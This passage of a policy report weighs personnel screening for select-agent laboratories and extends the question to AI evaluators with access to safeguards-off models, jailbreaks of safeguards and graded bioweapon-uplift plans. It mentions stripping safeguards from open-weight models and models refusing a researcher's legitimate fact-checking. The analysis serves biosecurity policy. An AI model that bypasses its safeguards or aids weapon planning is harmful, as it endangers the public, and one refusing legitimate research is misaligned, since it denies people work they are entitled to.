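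- Removing an officer took a lot of time and work, and the Army was short of psychiatrists.
- The detailed notes on his behavior stayed at each post and were destroyed when he moved. The evaluations that followed him were all positive.
- He was about to transfer, so his superiors could leave the problem to the next base.
- Some officers worried that disciplining a Muslim for his political statements would look like discrimination.
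- Two FBI-led task forces knew about his emails to a foreign terrorist, and each thought the other was monitoring them.

Most of these are ordinary problems in any large organization. A rule telling people to report does little to fix them, since Hasan's supervisors already knew what he was saying. Bunn and Sagan recommend that managers ask what incentives their staff have to report a problem and how they could test whether reports get through. A laboratory could run such a test before any theft occurs, by sending a realistic but fictional concern through its own system and timing how long it takes to reach someone who can act.

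### What the official reviews found

Official reviews of these programs have mostly examined whether officials carry out the procedures properly. The U.S. Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, for example, concluded that the FBI was managing the Security Risk Assessment effectively, noting that it had set goals for processing applications, monitored its progress and created an appeals process. An agency can do all of this well even if the check prevents no misuse.

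In 1988, the Defense Department hired a contractor to study its nuclear personnel reliability program. The initial findings were that the program was effective in ensuring that people were reliable and suitable. The Departments of Defense and Energy reported this to the president in September 1989, after three of the four Bangor cases had happened. The departments' summary doesn't include how the contractor measured effectiveness.

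GAO's auditors were more critical. At one of the four sites they visited, they read 54 personnel files and found six people who had used drugs before joining the military, including one who had admitted to using marijuana 20 to 30 times in high school. The files didn't record why officials had approved these six people. GAO recommended better training, clearer criteria and more emphasis on reports from colleagues. A contractor, possibly the same one, had already proposed most of these changes in 1989. GAO stopped its fieldwork early because the department was revising the rules. It did not try to measure whether the program reduced misuse.

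NSABB asked about effectiveness more directly than any of these reviews. Its working group consulted people who ran programs at the Army, the Energy Department, NIH and several other institutions, along with intelligence officials and experts in psychological assessment. The board also held a public meeting in April 2009. It found "very little evidence" that the additional checks in a reliability program could detect people who pose an insider threat, and it thought a national program could do more harm than an insider would.

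This was a judgment that evidence was lacking, not a finding that the programs fail. The board made no comparison of its own and had no large set of cases to work from. It stated in its guiding principles that reliability measures can reduce the insider threat but never eliminate it. That belief is reasonable, but the board offered no measurement to support it.

NSABB also didn't hold its preferred alternative, engaged leadership, to the same standard. It reported that many of the people it consulted considered this the best defense against insiders. The idea is plausible, because a supervisor who knows the staff well is more likely to notice when someone changes. But the board relied on what people told it, and managers of reliability programs could offer the same kind of testimony.

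To get better evidence, the board recommended that any institution adopting a reliability program monitor the program's costs, impact and effectiveness and share the results. If many laboratories did this in the same way, researchers could at least compare how quickly concerns reached someone who could act on them.

Ten years later, Schouten called reliability programs "imperfect solutions" and pointed to people with clearances who had gone on to commit theft, espionage and mass shootings. These cases show that the programs sometimes fail. They don't show how many people the programs stop, so they do little to strengthen or weaken the board's verdict.

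A program might also cause some of the misuse it is meant to prevent. The National Research Council reported a concern among experts that people who find screening unfair or intrusive, including those who pass, could become disgruntled. It found no clear evidence that this affects how they behave later.

### The best case for the programs

The best evidence for deterrence comes from military drug testing. Abrams reports that early surveys found similar levels of drug use among service members and civilians. In 1981, the armed forces adopted a "zero tolerance" policy, backed by widespread urine tests. By 1985, about 14% of service members aged 18 to 25 had used drugs in the previous 30 days, compared with 29% of civilians the same age. Abrams thought the tests and the policy almost certainly caused the fall in military drug use.

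This is a much better comparison than any available for insider misuse, because drug use is common enough to measure and there is a large group of untested civilians. Some service members may have lied in the surveys, but the nuclear program's own records also show a sharp drop in removals for drug abuse, which suggests that the fall in drug use was real.

The military had much less success with alcohol. It tried education, stricter enforcement of drunk-driving rules, and controls on the price and availability of alcohol on bases. Average consumption fell, but dependence stayed about the same, and in 1985 heavy drinking was still almost twice as common among service members as among civilians. The difference between the drug and alcohol results suggests that deterrence works best when an objective test can catch people and the penalty is certain. No comparable test can detect a plan to steal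 a pathogen, so the success with drugs may not carry over to preventing theft.

Another argument for reliability programs is that they get help to troubled staff early. The nuclear program encouraged people to take themselves off duty when stress or illness might affect their judgment, and GAO noted that losing certification wasn't a punishment. If someone had reported the Marine at Bangor, he would have lost his certification, according to Abrams, and he might also have received help. Preventing a suicide is worth a great deal, even if he would never have harmed anyone else, but it is a benefit to staff rather than evidence that the program reduces insider misuse.

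Defenders can also cite at least one plot that monitoring seems to have stopped. President Obama ordered federal agencies to set up programs to detect insider threats, and Schouten wrote that this effort was "likely responsible" for preventing a planned act of mass violence by Christopher Hasson, a Coast Guard lieutenant with far-right motives. The case supports monitoring employees after hiring rather than screening them beforehand. Hasson's plan also didn't depend on misusing a protected material, so it is better evidence that monitoring can find a dangerous employee than that it can protect a pathogen or a weapon.

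Bunn and Sagan, who collected many of the failures, still think it is important to screen employees and monitor them afterwards. They advise assuming that some dangerous people will get through, and keeping other protections against theft even when every employee seems reliable.

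## What does screening cost research and recruitment?

A screening program with unproven benefits could still be worth having if its downsides were small. Some of the downsides are financial, such as fees for background checks and salaries for people waiting to start work. Others are harder to measure. A scientist who poses no threat may lose a job over a mistaken result, and another may never apply because they don't want to discuss their marriage with a psychologist.

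### Money and staff time

Most of what we know about costs at civilian laboratories comes from interviews. Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018), in *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, asked university researchers, safety officers, public health laboratories and drug companies what the select-agent rules had cost them. Screening one person for Tier 1 access could cost over $2,000, so a laboratory screening 50 people might spend more than $100,000. It's unclear how much of this recurs every year. Setting up screening programs also took a lot of time from lawyers, health services, personnel departments and local police, and some institutions pay for a psychiatrist to review staff annually. The interviews covered a limited number of institutions, so they don't show how common these costs are.

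The cost per person depends mostly on how much human judgment a program needs. CISA's watchlist check for chemical sites cost only about $1 per person a year because it was mostly automated. At the other extreme, the Energy Department's Human Reliability Program requires four reviews of every member each year. Running costs for the nuclear and Army programs are hard to find, so this rough estimate uses invented figures for time and pay. If each member's reviews take 20 hours of staff time a year at $100 an hour, a site with 1,000 members would spend $2 million a year, not including drug tests.

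The number of people who need screening also depends on a building's layout. Many universities rearranged their laboratories so that fewer people could reach Tier 1 agents and fewer needed assessment. Public health and veterinary laboratories often can't do this because their staff share open spaces, so they would have to enroll nearly everyone. Several gave up their Tier 1 status or stopped holding select agents altogether. Berger and colleagues report that the burden of the personnel programs and the cost of physical security were both major factors in these decisions, but the interviews don't show how much each contributed.

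Institutions mostly pay for screening from their general funds rather than from research grants. Companies that develop vaccines often avoid the cost by hiring contract laboratories, which then charge higher fees. The government funds most of this work, so it ends up paying for the screening and has less left for research unless its biodefense budget grows.

### Delay

Waiting for approval can cost more than the check. If a laboratory pays a researcher $80,000 a year and they can do nothing useful during a three-month wait, it loses $20,000, ten times the price of a $2,000 assessment. In practice, new staff often spend the wait learning procedures in a lower-security laboratory, so the loss is smaller. But they can't work with select agents unless an approved colleague escorts them throughout, which also takes up the colleague's time. Research grants also run on fixed schedules, so a delay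 in approval can make a team miss its targets.

Newcomers to the Army's main biodefense laboratory waited much longer for access after the anthrax letters. Lisa Hensley, a virologist there, needed about a month in 1998 to get into the highest-containment laboratory, according to Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*. By 2010, she said, a newcomer needed six to nine months to pass the background checks and the psychological and medical tests, and could then only begin training in a lower-level laboratory. This is one scientist's estimate, and the Army adds its own rules to the federal ones, so other laboratories may have been faster.

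Security clearances also take many months. *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026), from ClearanceJobs, a news and jobs site for people with clearances, gives times for the fastest 90% of contractors' cases, and a later ClearanceJobs article gives an average for all cases. ClearanceJobs' *Customer Experience Takes Central Stage in Security Clearance Reform* (2026) covers moderate-risk and high-risk government positions, many of which involve sensitive systems or data but don't require a traditional clearance.

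| Approval | Reported time | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Risk Assessment | One to a few months | US citizens, from interviews | Berger and colleagues |
| Moderate-risk position | 109 days | Federal vetting, 2026 | ClearanceJobs |
| High-risk position | 220 days | Federal vetting, 2026 | ClearanceJobs |
| Secret clearance | 156 days | Contractors, fastest 90%, late 2025 | ClearanceJobs |
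| Top Secret clearance | 227 days | Contractors, fastest 90%, late 2025 | ClearanceJobs |
| Top Secret clearance | 243 days | Average of all cases, 2026 | ClearanceJobs |

The older Top Secret figure leaves out the slowest tenth of cases, so comparing it with the newer one doesn't show that the process got slower. Earlier official figures are even less reliable. GAO found that much of the data the government reported from 2020 to 2024 underestimated how long clearances took.

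Investigation times alone could lead an employer to badly underestimate the wait for a Top Secret clearance. Investigators finished the fastest 90% of Top Secret investigations in an average of 57 days in early 2026, the best result in over a decade, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. But in the newer averages, the investigation took 97 days, and officials then took another 126 days to decide the case.

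### People wrongly excluded

By 2009, about 1 in every 1,400 Security Risk Assessment applications had led to a successful appeal. Those applicants presumably lost time but not their careers. The figure is a minimum for the assessment's mistakes because it leaves out people who were wrongly denied and didn't appeal. It also leaves out harmless people with an accurate but old conviction, because the rules were applied to them as written.

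Stricter programs exclude far more people, and nobody knows how many of them were harmless. Commanders removed 66,000 people from American nuclear forces between 1975 and 1990. Insider misuse is so rare that nearly all of them would probably never have misused a weapon, though many may have been unfit for the work in other ways.

Wrongly rejecting a candidate does more harm when the employer can't easily find someone else. The National Research Council pointed out that a manager with many qualified applicants can turn away a good one without much loss, but that there may be few candidates for a senior post in pathogen research. The federal check takes place after the institution has chosen someone for their skills, so a refusal means paying for another search, which may find nobody.

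Exclusion can harm a person beyond the loss of the job. According to NSABB's *Minutes of Meeting* (2009), several board members worried about damage to a person's career, reputation and privacy when an institution restricts their access. In a small field, colleagues will notice that someone has stopped going to the laboratory and may guess why.

Weighing each applicant's circumstances would be fairer than applying a fixed list, but the council thought it would almost certainly take longer and cost more. Since the check refused so few people, the council suggested weighing circumstances only on appeal. That seems a sensible compromise, because it would limit the extra work to a few dozen cases instead of thousands of applications.

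### People who never apply

In its 2009 report, NSABB warned that a burdensome national reliability program could drive young talent into other fields, isolate the scientists who remained, and push select-agent research out of universities and perhaps out of the United States. The board feared that these losses would weaken the country's defenses against disease.

These warnings were expert judgments about a program that the government never adopted. Scientists and administrators had raised similar concerns at a public meeting in April 2009, the month before the board's report. Slides from NSABB (2009) list "culture shock" and recruiting difficulties among the themes. The people consulted knew the field well, but many of them would have been subject to the new rules. According to Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, two of the board's members, Arturo Casadevall and David Relman, also argued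 in a separate paper that existing laws could hinder necessary research. The warnings may still be right, but they need checking against what researchers did.

Screening's effect on recruitment is hard to measure because a laboratory can count the applicants it refuses but not the people who never apply. The institutions that Berger and colleagues consulted said that the personnel rules had not stopped them from hiring skilled people. University officials said that researchers resented the intrusive questions and the time spent on yearly psychological assessments. The officials had not seen anyone leave the program to avoid them, but they thought frustration contributed to some decisions to leave the field.

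Fewer people and institutions have approval to work with select agents than in 2012. At the end of that year, 13,171 people and more than 400 institutions had approval, according to Morse. By the end of 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program counted 8,902 people and 230 institutions. The suitability assessments for Tier 1 agents, which the government introduced in 2012, may have contributed to the decline, but other security requirements became stricter in the same year, and funding and research interests may also have changed. The three institutions that withdrew in 2024 said they no longer needed select agents.

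Some of the decline may be good for security. To save money on screening, institutions gave fewer people access, and a laboratory with 10 insiders has fewer opportunities for misuse than one with 20. The decline matters more if it includes students who would have become specialists. Berger and colleagues warn that laboratories may train fewer students and visitors when each one needs costly approval.

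There is little sign that the work has left universities. In 2024, 38% of access approvals were at academic institutions, more than at any other type of institution, and the mix had stayed about the same since 2015. This is reassuring about the present rules, but it doesn't test the board's prediction about a much stricter program.

### Anthrax and Ebola research before and after the new laws

The best measurements of how the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism Preparedness Act affected research come from a 2010 study by Dias and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The researchers compared American publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws. For comparison, they also looked at *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the select-agent rules don't cover. They excluded papers that the laws wouldn't affect, such as reviews of earlier research,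 and used funding databases to calculate how many papers each million dollars produced. They also tracked who wrote papers together and interviewed scientists by telephone.

Morse gives the main results. The last column shows how much the cost of each paper rose.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
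| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The researchers described this as a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of select-agent research. But *Klebsiella* papers also became about 50% more expensive, so something other than the laws was raising costs. Dividing by that increase leaves about a 3.7-fold rise for anthrax and a 1.5-fold rise for Ebola. This adjustment assumes that, without the laws, costs in all three fields would have risen at the same rate.

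The law may not have caused the fall in papers per dollar. Morse points out that the study didn't account for the type of research, or for the rising price of laboratory animals and of animal experiments in high containment. A vaccine test in monkeys can cost far more than an experiment in a dish and still produce only one paper. Universities were also asking scientists to charge more of their salaries to grants. Funding rose sharply after the attacks, and money for new teams may take years to lead to publications. Shurtleff and colleagues describe how some agencies also added rules that were stricter than the law.

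Even if the laws caused the whole increase, screening would account for only part of it. Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, told Grant that the researchers she spoke to all complained about paperwork. Some said it doubled the time their work took, and that research money was going to cameras, guards and walls. Scientists had to record exact volumes even when they moved drops of a sample between containers in the same laboratory. The laws required only the Security Risk Assessment, not a full reliability program, so we can't use the study to estimate what psychological tests or continuing monitoring would cost.

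The other results were more encouraging. The number of papers published each year rose. New scientists entered research on live select agents, even after adjusting for increased funding, and more institutions took part. Military laboratories collaborated more. This was the opposite of the isolation NSABB had feared, at least under the lighter rules of the time.

But many of the newcomers didn't stay. Researchers who published on select agents left the field faster than before, while *Klebsiella* researchers did not. This finding comes closest to supporting the board's warning about losing talent, but the study doesn't show whether anyone left because of screening. Morse suggests that some of those who left may have been graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees.

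### Foreign researchers

Screening burdens foreign scientists more than Americans, even when the foreign scientists eventually pass every check. Berger and colleagues found that the Security Risk Assessment can take much longer for them because records from abroad are often missing or hard to get. A laboratory may have to pay someone's salary during the wait, so some laboratories stopped hiring foreign researchers. One large university veterinary laboratory, which often employed the spouses of foreign students as technicians, decided not to handle select agents at all, partly because getting those spouses approved was difficult.

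Some employers turn applicants away because approval would take too long, before anyone has found a problem with them. These applicants aren't counted as refusals, so a low refusal rate can make the system look more welcoming than it is. We don't know how many scientists with valid visas have lost jobs this way.

A clearance requirement would shut out even more people, since the government normally grants clearances only to US citizens. NSABB wanted the government to screen foreigners as rigorously as people born in the United States, but quickly enough that laboratories could still recruit them. Screening that is both rigorous and quick is hard when the records are in another country.

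Visiting scientists can use one current federal Security Risk Assessment at several institutions, but most institutions also make them join the local screening program, even if they already belong to one at home. Several institutions ended or greatly reduced their visiting programs because of the time and expense. Accepting one another's screening could save institutions some of that time and expense, though the host would have to trust the home institution's judgment.

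The evidence on international collaboration is mixed. Grant reported that American laboratories working on anthrax or Ebola were collaborating less with foreign ones, but the study by Dias and colleagues found that joint publications on Ebola had increased. Collaboration on anthrax fell in research that didn't involve live, dangerous bacteria, where the access rules should have mattered least. The scientists interviewed for the study said that their partnerships had survived but become slower and more tedious. Many of the obstacles involved moving samples rather than screening people. Hensley, for example, spent nine months trying to get a virus sample from Germany.

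### Medical privacy and discrimination

Health screening gives employers information they wouldn't normally have. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act generally stops employers from asking about disabilities before making a job offer, and limits the medical questions they can ask staff afterwards. A university that asked every applicant about past depression could therefore break the law. People at the 2009 consultation raised this problem, and NSABB found that most universities weren't equipped to handle the legal and privacy questions that psychological testing would create. It also noted that some state and local laws may restrict the use of credit checks in hiring.

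Even a rule that doesn't discriminate can put people off if they misunderstand it. The Security Risk Assessment excludes anyone with a dishonorable discharge. While the military still removed openly gay service members, this exclusion caused confusion about how the check treated sexual orientation. The National Research Council explained that people removed under that policy did not receive a dishonorable discharge unless a court-martial had convicted them of an offense. A sentence explaining this on the application form might have prevented much of the worry.

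Psychological tests can also work differently for different groups. People at the consultations asked how well a common personality test would work for the many select-agent researchers who grew up speaking another language. Employers would need to know this before using the scores, because a misunderstood question could make a healthy person look unstable.

### Does fear of losing access keep people from treatment?

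If researchers must report treatment for depression and may then lose access to their laboratory, they can keep working by not seeing a doctor, or by seeing one privately and not reporting it. Either way, the program has less information about them than it would if they trusted it.

No study seems to have measured how often people in reliability programs avoid mental-health treatment because of the rules. The National Research Council found that uncertainty about the mental-health rule was making researchers more worried, even though voluntary treatment doesn't disqualify anyone from select-agent work. That worry doesn't prove that anyone avoided treatment. Bruce Ivins left important facts out of his clearance forms, which shows that people do conceal their histories. But he continued to see therapists for years, so he is a poor example of someone the rules kept from treatment.

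The harm could be large even if only a minority reacted this way. Suppose ten laboratories each have 1,000 staff, 100 of whom have depression, and a reporting rule leads 20 of those 100 to avoid treatment. Across the ten laboratories, 200 people would go untreated. If 1 person in 10,000 is a dangerous insider, the laboratories would employ one, whom the rule might still miss. These numbers are invented, but researchers could get real ones by surveying staff anonymously or by comparing how often people seek treatment before and after they join a program.

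Existing programs try to reduce this fear. The Energy Department and the Army don't treat removal as a punishment, and the Defense Department's nuclear program lets doctors keep some details private. NSABB advised institutions to keep reports as confidential as possible, protect people who report in good faith and guard against malicious complaints. It thought fairness and confidentiality would encourage people to report their own problems as well as their colleagues'.

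These protections probably help but can't remove the whole penalty. A scientist on full pay may still miss the end of an experiment, lose a place on a paper and have to explain their absence. An institution could reduce these harms by finding the person useful work outside the restricted area and telling them in advance how they can return. It would then have to follow those rules in the first few cases, because colleagues will judge the program by what happens to people who speak up.

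### How much would employers pay anyway?

Defenders of screening can point out that research continued and, by some measures, grew. Scientists complained about the rules, but many supported them. In a survey by Sutton that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators said the government should regulate select agents, and they rated the Security Risk Assessment as the most effective part of the rules. Hensley told Grant, "We accept all the regulations as the price of doing business," though she added that they slowed the work.

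This is good evidence that moderate screening doesn't destroy a field, but weaker evidence that it does little harm. The rules came with a large increase in funding, and the field might have grown faster without them. A survey of select-agent researchers also misses those who left.

Many checks are already part of ordinary hiring, so a new program would add only part of their cost. NSABB recommended that institutions verify credentials and work history, search public records for misconduct, and contact previous employers rather than rely on reference letters. A careful employer would do most of this for any senior post. Some private employers go further, and in a 2001 survey cited by the National Research Council, 29% of the large organizations surveyed used some form of psychological testing.

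When the council wrote in 2009, drug testing was becoming common in industry and government but not in academia. The same screening program could therefore seem routine to someone who has worked for a military contractor and intrusive to a professor, and an employer that recruits from both groups would lose more of the professors.

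## What could an evaluator of AI models misuse?

Screening AI evaluators is easier to justify if their access would make a weapon much easier to build. Most evaluators have access to only part of what an attacker would want. A grader may read hundreds of answers without using the model, and a red-teamer may use the model for a week without seeing a graded plan.

The table lists what evaluators may hold and what would happen if one of them kept it.

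| Asset | What it adds to public sources | How easily someone can copy it | Whether the owner can take it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards-off model | Answers that public models refuse to give | The answers easily, the model itself rarely | Yes, but not saved answers |
| Working attack on safeguards | A way to get such answers from a public model | Very easily, perhaps from memory | No, but the developer may be able to block it |
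| Test questions with answers | A list of the problems that matter, with expert solutions | Easily | No |
| Graded plans | Expert corrections to a particular plan | Easily | No |
| Unpublished findings | Early knowledge of what a model can do or where it is weak | Very easily | No, but they lose value over time |
| Laboratory materials | Little, if the study uses harmless ones | Living cells multiply, but most supplies don't | Yes, but not the skills people learned |

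A safeguards-off model is the most flexible of these because the evaluator chooses what to ask it. Public models can refuse requests even from people with good reasons to ask. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, describes using AI agents to fact-check a review of biosecurity tests. Nearly every model refused at some point, and Turner ended up checking the review by hand.

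Developers can quickly end an evaluator's access to an unfiltered model. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026, with the biological content filter off. A tester can't keep the model afterward but could keep a record of its output. Turning off a filter also doesn't always remove every safeguard. GPT-5.5 still refused most attempts at several protein-design tasks, though it sometimes gave part of the answer anyway.

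A working attack on safeguards is easy to pass on, and one leaked copy could help thousands of people. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends keeping specific vulnerabilities private until the developer fixes them, or for a set period such as 12 months. Once a vulnerability is fixed, the attack no longer works, even if the evaluator remembers it.

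An attack's value also depends on how good the public safeguards are. In the 2025 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of the novices using AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards, so a secret attack would have helped them little. As safeguards improve, an attack that still works becomes more valuable, and so does an evaluator who knows it.

Test questions can be sensitive even without answers, because a good set shows which problems an attacker would have to solve. Ackerman and colleagues left an answer key out of their set of 1,010 prompts, which they said lowered the hazard of naming real pathogens. But 15 experts each received 200 to 400 of a model's replies to grade. A grader who kept copies would have some of the missing answers, along with notes on which were accurate.

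A graded plan may be more useful to an attacker than an ungraded one. A plan with four fatal errors won't work, but if an expert has marked the errors, the next reader knows what to fix. The marking scheme can be sensitive for the same reason. In one trial, Anthropic scored laboratory plans against a list of 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure.

An evaluator could misuse an unpublished finding, even if it is only the name of a model. Ackerman and colleagues tested a model that anyone can download, and withheld its name because it refused so few dangerous requests. Everyone who knew the name was trusted with it.

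In the published laboratory studies, physical materials are the least important thing an evaluator could misuse. Hong and colleagues used harmless materials and designed the tasks so that the products of one weren't used in the next. But participants could keep the laboratory practice they gained over an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or nearly 150 hours. The internet-only group got this practice too, so a study can train people who never use a model with its safeguards off.

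### How much does a safeguards-off model add?

The best controlled trials show that AI models help people with biology problems on a computer. The evidence from laboratories is much less clear.

| Trial | Participants | Task | Result with AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Core laboratory sequence | 5.2% finished | 6.6% with the internet only |
| Hong and colleagues | The same 153 | Growing cells | 68.8% succeeded | 55.3% with the internet only |
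| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Computer-based biology problems | Over 17% correct | About 5% with the internet only |
| Anthropic | 22 PhD-level biologists | Written laboratory plan | 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview | 6.6 with the older Opus 4.6 |

The laboratory trial is weaker evidence against uplift than its main result suggests. So few people finished that the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and grew cells about six days sooner. An earlier laboratory pilot by Anthropic also found no uplift, but it had only eight participants and used basic procedures.

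In the computer-based study, the figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose about 3.5-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%, which is still a large increase. The exception was a virology task for which the researchers gave participants the key scientific paper. The AI group scored 53% on it, against 58% for the group without AI. One possible reason is that much of the models' value lies in finding the right source. If so, an evaluator could leave with much of the benefit in a short reading list.

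Anthropic's trial with Mythos Preview comes closest to what a specialist evaluator might do. Biologists with no background in bioweapons or biodefense had 16 hours to write a complete plan for producing a virus in a laboratory. The 12 who used the model with its safeguards off did significantly better than a small group with only internet access. Nobody produced a complete plan, and all but two of the plans had at least four critical failures. The model averaged 4.0 failures when it worked alone as an agent, so the biologists seem to have added little.

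Older trials support the same conclusion. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, an essay on open-weight models, reports that Claude Opus 4 improved people's performance 2.53-fold in Anthropic's weapons-planning trials.

Expert opinion on newer models is mixed. Anthropic asked experts to use a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without safeguards and rate its uplift from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighboring fields. Two chemists rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. With so few chemists and such different scores, we can't say much about the model's uplift for chemical weapons.

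These results suggest that a safeguards-off model gives real help with planning and troubleshooting, especially to people with some training, but nobody has shown that it enables them to complete the laboratory work. This estimate of the model's help could soon be too low because the largest laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and Anthropic was more worried about Mythos 5 than about earlier models.

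For screening, the most important question is how much more a person can do with a safeguards-off model than with the public version of the same model. None of the trials in the table measures this. Most compare AI with the internet alone. Anthropic measured Mythos Preview's uplift against the tools available in 2023, which is a sensible way to track how the technology has changed but overstates what an evaluator gains from special access today.

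### Why the biggest expert may not be the biggest added risk

An expert in dangerous pathogens who tests a model may already know most of the information it can provide, and would still know it after losing access to the model. A novice starts with much less knowledge and so may learn more from the model, but may not be able to use what they learn.

Suppose that a specialist would succeed in making a weapon 50 times in 100 without the model and 52 times with it. A biologist from another field would go from 5 to 15, and a novice from 0 to 1. In this invented example, the specialist poses the greatest total risk, but giving the other biologist access to the model adds five times as much risk as giving it to the specialist.

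Some evidence suggests that people in the middle do gain most. Several of the experts who tested Mythos Preview independently concluded that the model "helps most where the user knows least." One cautioned that people working outside their own field may also fail to notice the model's mistakes.

Anthropic and Frontier Design Group tested this more directly with Mythos 5.1. They paired five biologists, two of whom specialized in plant disease, with AI specialists and gave each team 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. The teams with a plant disease specialist scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best team without one beat one of the teams with one on every measure. Five teams are too few to settle the matter, and the exercise tested planning to protect crops rather than to attack people.

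Complete novices have a harder time because the model makes mistakes. Red-teamers found that Mythos 5.1 made errors of scale and presented guesses as figures. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors, while others carried them into their plans. A group of Anthropic's science fellows who tried the model found they needed their own expertise to ask useful questions.

There is still good reason to worry about top experts, because helping them a little may matter more than helping novices a lot if the experts' weapons would be much worse. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents make biological design tools easier for novices to use and let experts test many more designs. In the Mythos Preview trials, experts could consistently build largely feasible attack scenarios with the model, while biologists without weapons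 expertise could not.

*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a 2026 survey of more than 100 national security experts. Respondents said that AI's main threat was making weapons accessible to less capable people and states. These are opinions rather than measurements, but they are another reason not to assume that the most published evaluator needs the closest screening.

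Evaluators who know no biology can also pose a risk. A software engineer who finds a way around a model's safeguards may not know how to use the model's output, but could sell the method to someone who does.

### What can people already get from open-weight models?

Instead of recruiting an evaluator, an attacker could use an open-weight model, which anyone with suitable computers can run because its developer has published the trained model itself. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) argues that people can probably remove the safeguards from every open-weight model, and that a developer can't undo a release. It also notes that the developer of a closed model can see who is using it and can restrict or withdraw it.

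The risk from an evaluator's access therefore comes from how much more the closed model can do with its safeguards off than the best open-weight model can do with its safeguards removed. If the two were equally capable, screening evaluators before they use the closed model would achieve little, although the test questions and graded plans might still need protection.

Open-weight models have been able to help with biology for some time. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* found that three models from 2024, including the open-weight Llama 3.1, gave accurate guidance on a difficult virology procedure. Ackerman and colleagues tested an open model that performed about as well as leading closed models on general benchmarks. After they used methods to bypass its safeguards, it refused only about 8% of their prompts.

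The best closed models were still ahead of open ones in April 2026, at least on one virology test. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 scored 52%, higher than any other model it had tested, open or closed. GPT-5.5 also beat every human expert who had taken the test. The only earlier model to do that was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is also closed.

Newer open-weight models may have narrowed the gap, but we can't tell from the official tests by how much in biology. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and later published its weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. CAISI (2026) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) assessed the model together but focused on its ability to carry out cyberattacks. UK AISI reported that it trailed the leading American closed models in this area. A model could trail them in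 hacking but match them in virology, or the reverse.

A comparison with older closed models is a rough substitute for the missing one. In the Mythos Preview trial, biologists averaged 4.3 critical failures with the new model, against 5.6 and 6.6 with two earlier ones. If today's open-weight models are about as good as those earlier models, which is a guess, an evaluator with access to the new model would avoid one or two more of the 18 possible critical failures. That is a real advantage, but not enough to make a hopeless plan work.

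The advantage also shrinks with time. Once an open-weight model matches the one an evaluator tested, the evaluator's saved conversations contain little more than what anyone can produce at home. A screening process that takes eight months could end up protecting material that no longer gives the evaluator much advantage.

Determined groups may also get what they want from public versions of closed models. Bettelheim and Owens quote Anthropic's description of "state actors of concern who routinely evade our access controls." A state that can do this has less reason to risk approaching an evaluator, unless the version without safeguards would give it much more useful answers.

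### How does an evaluator compare with a pathogen laboratory worker?

An evaluator who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the employer can't discover the copying by counting what it has. A laboratory worker who steals a pathogen has to remove physical material. An inventory may not reveal that a tiny sample is missing, but someone could at least check the freezer, the door and the vial.

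Logging each question an evaluator asks can help. Hong and colleagues recorded their participants' conversations with the models. But it's hard to recognize misuse in these records. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* warns that sophisticated users can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Red-teamers don't need to do this, because their job is to ask for dangerous information. The same conversation could come from an honest evaluator or one who plans to keep the answers.

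An evaluator could also decide to misuse information years after leaving the job, because they can still have the files or remember the important parts. A laboratory worker who leaves normally loses access to the pathogens.

An evaluator who wanted to cause harm would be at a disadvantage to a laboratory worker, mainly because the evaluator would start with only information. The laboratory worker may already have a dangerous strain, the equipment and the practical skill to handle it. Someone with only a good plan has to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and make the procedure work without being noticed. Hong and colleagues gave their participants a laboratory and supplies, and didn't study how they would acquire materials. Even so, only 9 of the 153 participants completed the core sequence with harmless substitutes.

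Anthropic argued in 2025 that cheaper DNA synthesis, standard kits and easily available equipment had made materials less of a barrier and knowledge a more important one. If that's right, leaked information becomes more dangerous over time. But the poor results in the laboratory trial suggest that practical work still stops most novices.

An evaluator seems more likely to do harm by passing information to someone else than by carrying out an attack. The harm would depend on who receives it. A leaked plan is of little use to a lone novice but might be very useful to a group that already has a laboratory and trained staff. A screen for evaluators would therefore need to look for vulnerability to bribery, coercion or recruitment, as well as for people who want to build a weapon themselves.

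The three scientists who questioned GPT-5.5 for SecureBio could judge its answers because they had 36 years of laboratory experience between them. A scientist who tests models and also works with live pathogens could combine a model's help with materials from the laboratory. Such a scientist may already have passed the checks for select agents, but an AI company would learn little from those checks about how the scientist handles confidential files.

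### Has an evaluator ever misused their access?

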